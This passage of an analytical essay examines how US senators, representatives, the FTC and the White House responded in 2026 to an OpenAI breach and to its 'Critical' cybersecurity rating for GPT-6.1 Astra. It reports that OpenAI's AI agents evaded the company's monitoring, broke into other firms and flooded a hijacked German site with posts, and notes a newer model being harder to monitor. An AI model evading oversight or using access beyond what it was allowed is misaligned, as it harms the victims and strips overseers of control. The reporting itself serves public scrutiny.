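| 29 September | President Trump and six companies | Signed a voluntary accord | Unclear |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | Sued OpenAI | The breach |

The breach figures in ten of the thirteen rows. The Critical designation is the stated reason for one, and that one came from Thailand.

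Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, shows the pattern most clearly because his letters came so soon after OpenAI's announcements. The first came three days after OpenAI's warning about Astra, and *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026) described it as a demand for information about the breach. The second came on 2 September, the day after OpenAI's first Critical designation, and was about the logs the company had not released and the limited scope of its investigation (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026). He was replying to answers from OpenAI, so he may have drafted much of the letter before the designation. But he was already watching the company closely, and he kept asking about the breach even though the designation gave him a new reason to question OpenAI.

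Andy Ogles, a Republican, and Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, requested a briefing from OpenAI before the Astra warning, so the label can't have prompted their request. They asked how OpenAI's models had got around the safeguards and why nobody had noticed sooner, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). The Kill Switch Act is older still. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, it would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. A Critical rating alone would therefore not give the department that power.

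The FTC, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, began its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, according to Axios. An official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September, so readers could easily have taken it for a reaction to the summer's events. The earlier start is evidence that some officials were examining AI companies without an admission or a new label to prompt them.

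### Senators who read past the label

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened his investigation on 9 September. In a six-page letter, described in MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), he accused OpenAI of knowing about rogue behaviour and letting the tests continue, referring to OpenAI's own admissions of 26 August. He also objected that the outside researchers had been unable to question the internal model that took part in 95% of the attack activity. He attached 16 questions and a broad request for documents.

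Hawley was responding to warnings about AI as well as to the breach. According to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026), his letter to Altman cited three Anthropic researchers who had said publicly that week that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. CyberScoop reported that he told OpenAI he would also look into "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products". Axios' account of the letter does not mention Astra's Critical rating.

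Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, did write about Astra. In his letter of the same day, published by his office, he asked why OpenAI had released a model it knew was harder to monitor, only weeks after its agents had evaded its monitoring. He also asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches, and whether OpenAI had rejected any of its recommendations. He did not mention the Critical rating in the letter. He was also troubled that agents had left nearly 20,000 posts on the hijacked German website over several weeks.

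Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, came closest to asking the question a Critical label should raise, which is on what grounds the model was approved for release. He asked OpenAI to publish the risk standard it had used to approve Astra and to say whether it had worked with government agencies on the evaluation, according to the Chinese news site TMTPost. He wanted the company to stop offering its models to the public if it could not show that they were safe and monitorable enough. He also asked for technical information to go to federal cybersecurity agencies.

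OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans answered the senators' inquiries in general terms. He called the breach a warning about increasingly capable AI and pointed to the company's investigation and published report (Associated Press, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach*, in Business Standard, 2026).

Three senators asked about monitoring and a break-in but not about the most severe rating a developer had yet given a model. One reason is that a breach can be investigated through its victims and logs. Blumenthal also pointed out that breaking into other firms could be a federal crime. A designation describes a danger that the company says it has already contained. To challenge it, a senator's staff would have to argue with OpenAI about exploit chains and thresholds.

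A designation can also reassure officials. OpenAI had found a dangerous ability, delayed the model, strengthened its safeguards and explained what it had done. An official with limited time could sensibly read that and move on to the unexplained breach. The admission about monitoring was less reassuring because OpenAI had not solved the problem. Safety researchers had also drawn public attention to it, and Blumenthal cited them.

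The label may gain more legal weight. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called in September for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", as quoted in Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Under rules based on capability instead of training compute, a finding like Astra's could create legal duties, and officials would have to care whether it was correct.

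Opinion polls have the same problem as the timeline. A poll from the spring, repeated in October, could show that people had become more worried about AI, but not whether the breach or the Critical label had worried them. To separate the two, a pollster would have needed answers collected between 21 July and 7 August, after the disclosure and before the warning about Astra. Each poll would also have to ask the same question, since having heard of a rating is different from being worried. With 1,000 people in each poll and opinion evenly divided, a change of less than about four percentage points could be chance.

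### The president's answer

President Trump had rejected the warnings. In mid-September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026), on the conservative opinion site RedState, said he resisted calls to slow American development because he thought China would benefit. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had made a related argument earlier that month, telling foreign ministers that the worst outcome was to be left behind.

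This differs from habituation, because someone who worries mainly about China has the same reason to reject the first warning as the tenth. The administration also did not ignore the labs in practice. It had forced Fable 5 offline in June, and it reviewed Astra before release.

On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The breach had raised questions about all three. The accord is not legally enforceable, and Trump vowed when he signed it never to "stifle" AI, so he could support oversight of the companies without agreeing that they should slow down.

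The day before, news had broken that OpenAI was withholding a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company set an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. CBS News ran the story under the headline *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. As with Mythos in April, readers could understand the warning without knowing what a tier meant, because a company had withheld a product. RedState, otherwise sceptical of the safety campaigners, accepted it as something Washington could judge by what had happened.

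The same article was much more critical of Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic that month. It reported that a communications firm with ties to the AI safety movement had worked with him, although he had told Fox News that no third party was involved. RedState conceded that this did not prove his predictions wrong. Critics had already suspected companies of marketing, and the article extended that suspicion to a former employee.

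### A quieter disclosure from Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. In the system card, the company repeated its CB-1 label for chemical and biological weapons. It also rated the risk from misalignment, the danger that the model acts against its developers' intentions, as "low", up from "very low" in the July card for Claude Opus 5.

The repeated label, like GPT-5's in 2025, gave readers almost no information. The change from "very low" to "low" was new, but the tier stayed the same, and readers would have noticed the change only by comparing the two cards. Its meaning is also unclear. The risk rose tenfold if "very low" meant one chance in 1,000 and "low" meant one in 100, but it only doubled if the words meant 1% and 2%. Or Anthropic may only have become less certain. A number would have let readers choose between these interpretations.

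Astra's decline in monitorability is the best available comparison, since it also had no tier of its own. Two senators asked about it within a week, after safety researchers pointed it out. They wrote their letters almost two weeks before the Opus 5.5 card came out, so the letters can't show whether anyone in Congress noticed the change at Anthropic. A reporter or an official asking Anthropic what had changed between July and September would be a sign that someone had noticed.

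### A second Critical model

OpenAI used the Critical label again on 5 November, 65 days after the first time, for GPT-6 Cyber. The circumstances were calmer, and because the model was sold for its hacking ability, the rating also described the product. The news service CNA still put "Critical" in its headline.

Eleven days later, California's attorney general filed his lawsuit over what OpenAI's agents had done in July. By then OpenAI had two models on the market with its most severe cybersecurity rating, but neither had that rating yet in July.
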